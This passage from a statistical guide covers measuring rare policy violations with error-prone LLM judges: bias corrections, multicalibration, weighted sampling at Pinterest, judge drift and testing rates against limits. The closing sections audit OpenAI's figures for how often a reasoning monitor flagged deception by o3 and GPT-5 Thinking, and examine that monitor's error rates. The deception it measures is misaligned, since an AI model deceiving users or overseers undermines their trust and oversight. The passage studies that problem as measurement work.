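Reusing one model's labels to correct another model's rate biases the comparison if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Fiedler derives the size of this bias.

Call the labelled model B and the unlabelled one A. The judge flags A's outputs at the rate

p_A = FPR_A + J_A·θ_A.

The analyst corrects this with B's error rates, which gives (p_A − FPR_B) / J_B. Subtracting the true rate θ_A and collecting terms gives the bias:

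bias = [θ_A·(Se_A − Se_B) + (1 − θ_A)·(FPR_A − FPR_B)] / J_B.

The numerator is the part of A's flagged rate that comes from the judge treating A differently from B. The correction divides by J_B because the judge shrinks true differences to J_B times their size, but the division also enlarges differences caused by the judge's behaviour. A mismatch of one percentage point becomes 1.1 points when J_B is 0.9 and 10 points when J_B is 0.1. Fiedler shows that any method of this kind that shares labels between models must use the factor 1/J, so PPI++ with shared labels has the same problem.

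Fiedler tested the problem on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the truth. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed. A third of the questions served as the validation set. The shared correction used labels from Qwen only, while PPI++ divided the same total number of labels between the two models. The last four columns give Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

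| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True | Raw | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
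| Law, Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In all eight comparisons, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw difference. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With the measured error rates, the formula gives a bias of about −46 points in Gemma's estimated accuracy, close to the actual error of −52.

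Some of that gap may come from the task. Fiedler asked the judges whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but scored them on whether the model's final answer was correct. If a model gave correct answers with thin explanations, a judge could reject them as instructed and still appear to have low sensitivity.

Giving each model its own labels removed the bias from sharing them but did not always produce a useful estimate. With Mistral Large in biology, model-specific Rogan–Gladen gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference. Across the eight comparisons, PPI++ was closer to the true difference than the raw difference was in six. In the other two, the raw rates for both models were off by similar amounts, so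 the errors nearly cancelled.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share labels, but a small one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In math, both intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet both shared corrections put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

J is even less useful as a warning when violations are rare. Doubling the running example's false positive rate changes J only from 0.895 to 0.890 but raises the corrected rate from 0.20% to 0.76%. It is better to compare false positive rates directly. People would have to label about 2,400 randomly chosen harmless outputs from each model before the expected difference between 0.5% and 1% reached two standard errors. Reading about 100 flagged outputs from each model gives similar evidence, because precision would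 be 27% for one and 15% for the other.

### Recalibrating for a new mix of topics

When only the mix of topics changes, an analyst may be able to reuse old labels by taking topic into account. A judge's scores are calibrated if they match the rate of violations, so that 30% of the outputs scored 0.3 are violations. The average of calibrated scores over a population estimates the share of its outputs that are violations. But scores can be calibrated overall while being too high for medical responses and too low for others, and the average becomes wrong when the share of medical responses changes.

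Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within many groups at once, including overlapping groups. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) form such groups by clustering similar texts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each text.

The medical example shows how this works with a yes-or-no judge. Suppose 0.2% of responses in each topic are violations and the judge catches 90% of them. In the validation data, 4% of medical flags and 64% of other flags are correct. The analyst gives each flagged response the value for its topic, gives unflagged responses a value of about 0.02%, and averages the values over the target outputs. The table compares this with other estimates after two different changes:

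| Estimate | Original traffic | Medical share rises from 10% to 22.5% | Violations double in every topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| Flagged rate | 0.68% | 1.18% | 0.86% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the original error rates | 0.20% | 0.76% | 0.40% |
| One calibration for all topics | 0.20% | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| Separate calibration for each topic | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.30% |

Calibrating by topic fully corrects for the new mix, while the other methods overestimate the rate. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*. They consider covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of a violation for any given input does not. The judge's error rates can then differ between populations, which biases the standard correction but not a multicalibrated estimate.

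In Linder and colleagues' simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment rates across US states from survey data and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They caution that the labelled data should cover the main ways target populations may differ. If the validation set contains no medical responses, for example, the analyst has no basis for calibrating them.

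The last column of the table shows a more serious limitation for safety work. If a new model breaks the policy twice as often on every topic, even the topic-specific calibration reports an increase of only about half. It assumes that the share of medical flags that are correct stays the same, but that share rises when violations become more common. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) sets out two alternative assumptions. Assuming that the judge's error rates stay stable suits a new model that receives the same requests. Assuming that each score keeps the same meaning suits an unchanged model that receives different requests.

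A new release often changes both the requests and the model's behaviour. An analyst could apply Rogan–Gladen separately within each topic and weight the results by the new mix of topics. This gives the true rate in both of the table's scenarios and assumes only that the judge's error rates stay the same within each topic. A new writing style or attack can still break that assumption, in which case it is safer to label a new random sample of the target outputs.

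Fine groups also need many labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the allowed calibration error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many samples. Rare violations vary less than the worst case, but a validation set with 200 violations spread evenly over 20 topics still has only ten per topic. An analyst with a set that size should use a few broad groups, chosen where the judge's error rates are known to differ most.

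## Measuring very rare violations and following them over time

Analysts usually start by labelling more outputs when they want to measure a rarer violation or see whether its rate has changed since last month. This reduces random error but not the judge's false-flag rate, and false flags can make up most of the measured rate when violations are very rare.

### Why a larger sample is not enough

Take the case mentioned earlier, in which the prevalence and the false positive rate are both 0.1% and the judge's sensitivity is 90%. In 100,000 outputs the judge makes 90 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so the flagged rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Labelling more outputs only narrows the interval around 0.19%:

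| Outputs labelled | 95% interval around the flagged rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.105% to 0.275% |
| 100,000 | 0.163% to 0.217% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.181% to 0.198% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.187% to 0.193% |

The bias exceeds the standard error in any sample of more than about 2,300 outputs.

The flagged rate stays at or above the false positive rate, however rare violations become. If the true rate fell tenfold, to 0.01%, the flagged rate would fall only to 0.109%, and more than nine in ten flags would be false. To measure true rates near or below the false positive rate, an analyst has to find a judge with fewer false positives, have people check the flags, or measure the false positive rate very precisely and subtract it.

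### Sampling risky outputs more often

Random error is easier to reduce. A score that takes little compute, such as the output of a small classifier, can direct the judge towards outputs that are more likely to be violations. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs people label applies the same idea.

Suppose a million responses contain 1,000 violations, and a classifier puts 20,000 of the responses in a risky group. That group contains 800 of the violations, and the other 980,000 responses contain the remaining 200. The analyst can label 10,000 responses, and we assume for now that every label is correct. A random sample of 10,000 would include about 10 violations. Sampling 5,000 responses at random from each group would yield about 201, about 200 of them from the risky group.

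Violations make up 2% of this sample, 20 times the true rate, so the analyst has to undo the oversampling by weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of selection. Responses in the risky group had a 1 in 4 chance and count as four each. The others had a 1 in 196 chance and count as 196 each. The estimated total is 200 × 4 + 1.02 × 196, or 1,000 violations, which is correct. In general, if output i had a chance πᵢ of selection and Yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate for N outputs is

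θ = (1/N) · Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ.

This is correct on average for any split that gives every output some chance of selection, but the precision varies greatly:

| Labels in the risky group and the rest | Violations found | Responses that each label in the rest stands for | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 9,800 (random sample) | 10 | 100 | 0.032 points |
| 2,200 and 7,800 (best split) | 90 | 126 | 0.018 |
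| 5,000 and 5,000 | 201 | 196 | 0.021 |
| 9,900 and 100 | 396 | 9,800 | 0.14 |

The last split finds the most violations and gives by far the worst estimate. About 98% of the time, its 100 labels outside the risky group include no violations, and the estimate is about 0.08%. The rest of the time, a single violation among those labels counts as 9,800 and pushes the estimate above 1%.

Weighting does not lower the floor either. Suppose the analyst uses the even split with the judge described above. The sample then has about 181 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 95% of the flags are correct, and anyone who looked only at them would think the judge was excellent. But five of the false flags are outside the risky group and count as 196 responses each. The weighted estimate is therefore 900 correct flags and 999 false ones per million responses, or 0.19% again.

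### Rare outputs from a single prompt

A model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then produce something harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports prompts for which harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. It estimates the probability of such outputs by importance sampling. This method draws outputs from a second, less safe model and weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. If the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the second gives it once in 100, each occurrence in the second model's samples counts as one hundredth.

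Extreme weights are a problem here too. If the second model rarely gives a harmful answer that the original model gives more often, the sample will usually miss that answer, and the answer will have a huge weight when it does appear. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that the estimator can collapse even though the sample contains more harmful outputs.

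Williams and colleagues suggest that oversampling and correction could in future be used to estimate the rate of failures as rare as one in ten million conversations. They add that this would not help if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't trigger.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Dobi and colleagues describe a weighted sampling system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system measures content posted by users, but the same estimation method applies to language model outputs. A developer would sample responses instead of posts and usually count each response once instead of counting views.

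Each post gets a sampling weight

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's enforcement models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε keeps posts with very low scores in the running. Posts without a score get the day's median. The chance p of picking a given post on each draw is its weight divided by the total weight. With Y equal to 1 if the judge flags the post and 0 if it doesn't, the estimated share of views that went to violations is

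θ = Σ(C·Y/p) / Σ(C/p).

The risk score affects only which posts the judge reads, so Pinterest can change its enforcement thresholds without changing what the metric means. One daily sample also gives separate estimates by country, content age and where on the site people saw the content.

Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so these factors don't show how rare the violations were.

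To test stronger weighting, the team simulated 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of them violations, and drew 10,000 at a time:

| Exponent on the risk score (γ) | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, the sample had ten times as many violations as at γ = 1, but the interval was wider than with no risk score. Using γ = 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but left less margin for error. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

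They also monitor the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the weight each post carries in the estimate. It equals the number of labels when all weights are equal and shrinks when a few posts carry most of the weight. At γ = 4 it was about 1% of the number of labels, as it is for the most uneven split in the two-group example. But a stable effective sample size does not rule out other problems. When the team made the simulated risk score less accurate, the effective sample size did not fall, yet the interval widened by up to 63% because the sample contained fewer violations. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, so the less accurate score did not bias it.

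### How accurate the judges are

Before Pinterest launches a metric, the judge has to meet a minimum standard on a set of posts labelled by policy experts. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compare several judges on such a set for adult content. They give each result as a difference, in percentage points, from a single non-expert reviewer:

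| Labeller | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt tuned for few false positives | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 |

A false positive rate can't be below zero, so the single reviewer's must have been at least 2.8%. That puts the tuned GPT-5's at 2.3% or more and Gemini 2.5 Pro's above 50%. The set has similar numbers of violations and non-violations and deliberately includes difficult cases, so these are not error rates for ordinary posts. The set is useful for choosing a judge, but not for determining whether the false positive rate in daily use is 0.1% or 0.01%.

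Later judges came closer to human reviewers. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language-model verdicts had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, but its sensitivity was also 5.0 points lower. In another area, both rates were within 0.6 points of the reviewer's.

Dobi and colleagues measure the judge's errors in daily use by sending some of each day's sampled posts to people and applying the same weights. The weights matter if the judge errs more often on popular posts. Suppose 1% of harmless posts get half the views, and the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of those posts but 0.1% of the others. Its false positive rate is about 0.1% per post and 0.2% per view, and a violation rate based on views must be corrected with the per-view rate.

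### How small a change the system can detect

Pinterest averages its estimates over seven days and compares one week with another. If daily errors are independent, the smallest relative change that this comparison will detect 80% of the time, using a 5% significance level, is about

0.76 · h/θ,

where h is half the width of the daily 95% interval. A daily interval of ±8% therefore allows the team to detect a change of about 6%. Dobi and colleagues report detectable changes of 6.0% with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% with 100,000 and 5.0% with 10,000, for three policy areas that differ in prevalence and in the quality of the risk score.

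These percentages refer to the measured rate, which understates relative changes in actual violations when many flags are false. If the running example's judge labelled 100,000 random responses every day, the detectable change under the formula would be 5.7% of the 0.679% flagged rate. Dividing that change by Youden's J gives a change of 0.043 percentage points in the true rate, or 22% of its 0.2% value.

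Daily errors may also be correlated. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, the standard error of a weekly average is 56% larger than the formula gives. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations. They find that much of the daily variation comes from the judge's decisions and changes in topics, so more labels would not reduce it.

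The system alerts a staff member when the weekly change exceeds the detectable change for that policy. This threshold is stricter than the one used for the 80% figure, so a true change of that size would trigger an alert about half the time. With no real change and independent errors, about 0.5% of comparisons would trigger an alert, or roughly two days a year if the comparison runs daily.

To find out what happened, policy experts then review heavily viewed posts that the judge keeps flagging and decide whether each reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a mistake by the judge. Pinterest stores the samples, weights and the judge's explanations, so staff can trace a change without running a new study.

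A developer should also expect violation rates to fluctuate ordinarily. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category's rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes were between models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

### When to publish the uncorrected rate

Pinterest normally publishes the judge's rate without a Rogan–Gladen correction and monitors the error rates separately. Dobi and colleagues consider correction worthwhile once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, at which point about 10% of flags are false.

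The rule avoids corrections that add more error than they remove. If the measured rate is 0.20% and the false positive rate is 0.02%, false flags add 0.02 percentage points to the measured rate. Correcting for them with 1,000 labelled non-violations would add a standard error of about 0.05 points. An uncorrected series also doesn't jump each time someone re-estimates the judge's error rates.

The rule covers only false flags, not missed violations. In the same example, if the judge catches 90% of violations, the true rate is also 0.20%, because the misses and false flags cancel. If it catches only half, the true rate is 0.36%.

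The rule is also too loose for tracking changes. If the false positive rate rose from zero to the limit, the measured rate would rise by 11% with no change in the number of violations. The system can detect changes of 5% to 6.5%, so a rise in false positives could trigger an alert before it triggered a correction.

Checking the condition by testing the judge on harmless outputs takes many labels. By the 3/n rule, an analyst needs this many harmless outputs without a single false flag:

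| Measured rate | Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 63.4 per 100,000 (GPT-5.4, harassment) | 6.3 per 100,000 | 47,000 |
| 3.7 per 100,000 (GPT-5.4, self-harm) | 0.37 per 100,000 | 810,000 |

Checking only the outputs the judge flags takes far less human work. If people check 29 randomly chosen flags and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all flags are false, however rare the violation is. But a good judge, with only 5% of its flags false, would pass this test just 23% of the time. It would pass about 80% of the time if people checked about 200 flags and allowed up to 12 false ones. At the self-harm rate, the judge would have to label about 5.4 million random outputs to produce 200 flags.

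With weighted sampling, people must choose which flags to check in proportion to the number of outputs each flag represents. In the two-group example, if they chose 29 flags without regard to weight, there would be about a one in five chance that all 29 were correct, even though more than half of the flags, counted by weight, are false. One day's sample has only about six flags from outside the risky group, so the check needs flags from several days.

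### Separating a new judge from a new model

A judge update can look like a change in the model's behaviour. If an update raised the judge's false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, the measured rate in this section's first example would rise by about a tenth.

Newer versions of a judge are not necessarily stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient, while Gemma appeared stricter on a small test set but showed no clear change on a larger one. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each.

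Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before switching judges. If the new judge can no longer separate good items from bad, the team should not use it. If its ranking of items differs from the old judge's by more than its ordinary random variation, the team should rescore the old items. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, recalibration may be enough. For rare violations, an audit of this size can catch a broken judge but not a small change in the false positive rate. Even if the judge flagged none of 200 harmless outputs, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

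Fixing the judge's version and prompt prevents many of these changes, but providers eventually retire old models. Before switching, the analyst should therefore run the new judge on stored samples from earlier periods. Suppose the flags per 100,000 outputs are as follows:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| March sample, old model | 190 | 230 |
| April sample, new model | 191 | 232 |

A chart that changed judges in April would show a rise from 190 to 232, or 22%, even though either judge alone shows almost no change between the models. If the two judges showed different changes, one of them would probably be scoring the new model's outputs differently than the old model's, and people would need to read some of the flags.

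Dobi and colleagues record the judge, prompt and policy versions for each run and periodically relabel old samples. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's failure rates on hard prompts after its graders changed. In the August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change. For older models, the update gives scores for the latest versions, which may not describe the models as first released.

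Some judge updates happen without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of chatbot responses. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the change in only four runs.

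Repeated checking needs a statistical test designed for it. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run after every new anchor score, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with one unit. If the judge has not changed, the bets break even on average, so the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. Li ran ten such tests, one for each direction of change on each of five rating scales. This limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10% however long the monitoring lasts, and the observed rate was 3%.

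Li's anchors have quality scores, which vary much more than verdicts on rare violations. Among 200 ordinary harmless outputs, doubling a false positive rate of 0.1% would add only 0.2 false flags on average. Anchors for a rarely broken policy should therefore include many violations and borderline harmless cases, where a changed judge is most likely to give a different verdict. Relabelling a large random sample then shows how much the change affects the measured rate.

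Tian and colleagues use two checks to distinguish technical faults from changes in content. They rerun the same judge and prompt on an unchanged set of expert-labelled posts, and a different result suggests a fault such as a software bug. They also test the judge on newly added posts, and worse results suggest that it is less accurate on new kinds of content.

When the policy changes, the old expert labels no longer match its definition of a violation. Tian and colleagues have experts relabel the same posts under the new policy, which shows how many posts change category before anyone changes the judge. They then test each judge against only the new labels. To continue a time series across the change, the analyst also has to relabel earlier samples under the new policy. Otherwise, a broader definition of harassment would make the model seem to harass people more often even if its behavior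 hadn't changed.

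## Testing a rate against a limit, and checking a published one

A developer may need to show that a violation rate is below a fixed limit, such as 0.1% of responses. An estimate of 0.08% doesn't settle this, because the true rate could still be above the limit. Statisticians therefore assume the model is at or over the limit, and pass it only if the data would be surprising in that case. At the usual 5% level, a model exactly at the limit should pass this test no more than one time in 20. The test can also wrongly fail a model that is below the limit. The chance that it passes such a model is called its power.

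### Translating the limit

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapt this test to a judge that makes mistakes. They convert the limit on violations, L, into a limit on flags:

p_L = FPR + (Se − FPR)·L.

Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The limit on the flag rate is then 0.05% + 0.8995 × 0.1%, or about 0.14%. In 100,000 responses, a model exactly at the limit would produce about 90 correct flags and 50 false ones.

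Comparing the flagged rate with 0.1% directly would be a mistake. A model with a true rate of 0.06% would produce about 104 flags and fail. If the judge caught only 40% of violations and had a false positive rate of 0.01%, models with true rates of up to about 0.22% would pass.

A model at the limit could also produce fewer than 140 flags by luck, and the measured error rates could be wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore set the cut-off lower:

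c = p_L − 1.645·√[p_L(1 − p_L)/n + L²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − L)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀].

As before, n is the number of outputs the judge labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled violations and non-violations. The square root is a standard error, and 1.645 standard errors correspond to a one-sided 5% test. The model passes if its flagged rate is below c.

The table applies this test to 100,000 responses, with 200 labelled violations. The middle column assumes that the measured error rates equal the true ones. The last column allows them to vary and gives the chance of passing for a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit.

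| Labelled non-violations | Most flags that still pass | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate known exactly | 120 | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 117 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 98 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 55 | 6% |

With 2,000 labelled non-violations, the cut-off is barely above the 50 false flags the judge would raise on a model with no violations. An 80% chance of passing the model would require about 25,000 labelled non-violations. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the first row and the others the "Oracle Gap". They prove that the test always has less power when the analyst has to estimate the judge's error rates.

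### What the guarantee covers

Feng and colleagues call their control of wrong passes a finite-sample guarantee. Their theorem limits the chance of a wrong pass to 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, but it doesn't give the size of that term. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures or very small validation sets, and suggest exact binomial intervals in those cases.

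In the example, rare false flags make the test too strict. With 10,000 labelled non-violations, a model exactly at the limit passes only about 2% of the time. If the validation set happens to contain more false flags than expected, the limit on flags rises, but so does the allowance for uncertainty.

Having too few labelled violations is more dangerous. Suppose the judge's true sensitivity is 50% and the validation set contains three violations. The judge will catch all three one time in eight, and the formula then uses a sensitivity of 100%. This sets the limit on flags at 0.15% when it should be 0.10%.

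Choosing the judge on the same labels also makes wrong passes more likely, because the judge that looks best may do so only by chance. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on a separate set of labels. If that is impossible, the analyst can divide the 5% by the number of judges tried, for example testing each of five candidates at 1%.

### How the test performed

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They then tested two small models as classifiers of toxic comments and hate speech, and a third, Alpaca-7B, on safety prompts. Llama models acted as judges. The rate of wrong passes stayed near or below 5%.

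The test had considerably more power than one using only human labels when the judge was good, but less when the judge was poor. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than either. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their method shows the judge's error rates, which helps an analyst choose a judge. None of these experiments resembles a search for violations that occur at a rate of 0.1%.

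Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when, in large samples, using the judge improves on human labels alone. For a model close to the limit, this is the same condition Lee and colleagues give for a corrected judge to be more precise than people labelling random outputs. The judge in this example meets it if the true rate is 0.1% but not if it is 0.05%. When a model is well below the limit, false flags outnumber violations and the judge adds less information.

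Testing this limit takes much less work if people read the flags. A model with a true rate of 0.05% would produce about 95 flags, of which about 45 would be correct. The one-sided 95% upper limit for a count of 45 is about 58. Dividing by a sensitivity of 90% gives at most 64 violations per 100,000, well below the limit of 100. The model would pass even if the judge caught only 58% of violations, so a rough measurement of sensitivity is enough, and the false positive rate isn't needed.

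### Getting more from few labels

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses scarce labels more efficiently by estimating prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate together. The method chooses the values that make the observed labels most likely, while restricting each error rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human-labelled outputs. This restriction can introduce bias, but it stops the estimates from drifting to implausible values.

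In their experiments, the restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs as one group. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. Getting a 30% reduction by labeling more outputs instead would take roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

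The method produces an estimate and doesn't limit the chance of passing an unsafe model. It could also mislead when violations are very rare. Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs and find no violations and no false flags. With a uniform prior, an equal-tailed 75% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 13 to 210 per 100,000. Its lower end is above the rate of 8.6 flags per 100,000 that OpenAI forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the method would treat all of those flags as false and estimate that there were no violations.

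### When the error rates are known only as ranges

Sometimes an analyst knows only that each error rate lies within some range. For a given flagged rate, assuming a higher sensitivity or a higher false positive rate lowers the corrected prevalence. The highest possible prevalence therefore comes from the low ends of both ranges, and the lowest from the high ends:

(p − FPR_high) / (Se_high − FPR_high) ≤ θ ≤ (p − FPR_low) / (Se_low − FPR_low).

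A negative lower bound becomes zero. The table shows what a flagged rate of 0.12% implies, leaving aside sampling error in that rate:

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Possible prevalence | Below a limit of 0.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.078% | Yes |
| 80% to 95% | 0.05% | 0.074% to 0.088% | Yes |
| 90% | 0.02% to 0.08% | 0.044% to 0.111% | Unclear |
| 80% to 95% | 0.02% to 0.08% | 0.042% to 0.125% | Unclear |
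| 50% to 95% | 0.02% to 0.08% | 0.042% to 0.200% | Unclear |
| 80% to 95% | Unknown | 0% to 0.150% | Unclear |

With the ranges in the fourth row, a flagged rate below 0.10% would mean the model is under the limit, and one above 0.175% would mean it is over. If the rate falls between those values, the analyst needs better error rates or human checks of the flags.

If the ranges are confidence intervals, each has some chance of missing the true value. With 98.3% intervals for the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most about 5%.

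An analyst who knows nothing about the false positive rate can still use the earlier upper bound, the flagged rate divided by the lowest plausible sensitivity. OpenAI's harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 would meet a limit of 0.1% if the grader caught at least 8.6% of violations, ignoring sampling error and any difference between the simulation and real use. A very low flagged rate can therefore be enough to show that a limit is met, even when it is a poor estimate of the true rate.

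### Auditing OpenAI's deception figures

A reader can check a published rate with the same arithmetic. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. This monitor, mentioned earlier, had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84% on an internal validation set.

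Some readers took the flagged rates as the true ones. *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank AEI, reports deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of o3's responses and in 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

If the precision was 81% for both models, the true rate is the flagged rate times 0.81, divided by the recall of 0.84. That gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5 Thinking, close to the raw figures because the misses and false flags nearly cancel.

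But precision normally falls when violations become rarer. Suppose that OpenAI measured the 81% precision on traffic like o3's and that the monitor's error rates were the same for both models. False flags then make up 19% of the 4.8% of o3's responses that the monitor flagged, or 0.91% of all its responses. Dividing this by the 95.4% of responses that were not deceptive gives a false positive rate of 0.96%. The corrected rate for GPT-5 Thinking is then (2.1 − 0.96) / (84 − 0.96), or about 1.4%.

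| Assumption | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| Precision is 81% for both models | 4.6% | 2.0% | 56% |
| Precision is 81% for o3, same error rates for both | 4.6% | 1.4% | 70% |
| Precision is 81% for GPT-5 Thinking, same error rates for both | 5.3% | 2.0% | 61% |

The monitor would have equal precision on both models only if its false positive rate were less than half as high for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. That is possible, but assuming the same rate for both is the more natural starting point.

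The 81% may not apply to either model's traffic, because the card doesn't give the share of deceptive conversations in the validation set. If half of them were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84% would imply a false positive rate of 19.7%. The monitor could not have had that rate in production, where it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses. For the false positive rate to be the same in production, at most about 10% of the validation set could have been deceptive. If the share was larger, the harmless conversations in the set must have been harder to judge than ordinary ones.

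The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. If the judge has a sensitivity of 84% and the same false positive rate on both models, that false positive rate must be between zero and 2.1%. Across that range, deception fell by 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points, but the relative reduction could be anywhere from 56% to 100%.

If the monitor was less sensitive to deception by GPT-5 Thinking than by o3, the improvement could look larger than it was. With a false positive rate of 0.96%, the two models would be equally deceptive only if the monitor caught about 26% of GPT-5 Thinking's deception. That seems unlikely, because in later tests, which OpenAI added to the card in April 2026, monitors could generally infer more from GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning than from o3's.

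To settle the question, the card would need to include the four counts behind the precision and sensitivity, separately for each model, and explain how staff chose the validation conversations. Reading about 100 random flags from each model would also help, because precision for GPT-5 Thinking would be 81% under the first correction but only about 55% under the second.

### How recent system cards report grader error

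System cards from the second half of 2026 include useful warnings about graders, but the rates discussed here appear without the grader's sensitivity or false positive rate beside them. In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July, OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may have limited precision, especially for rare behaviours, but considers them useful for showing the direction of change. The card's significance test for differences between models doesn't account for a grader making more mistakes on one model than on the other.

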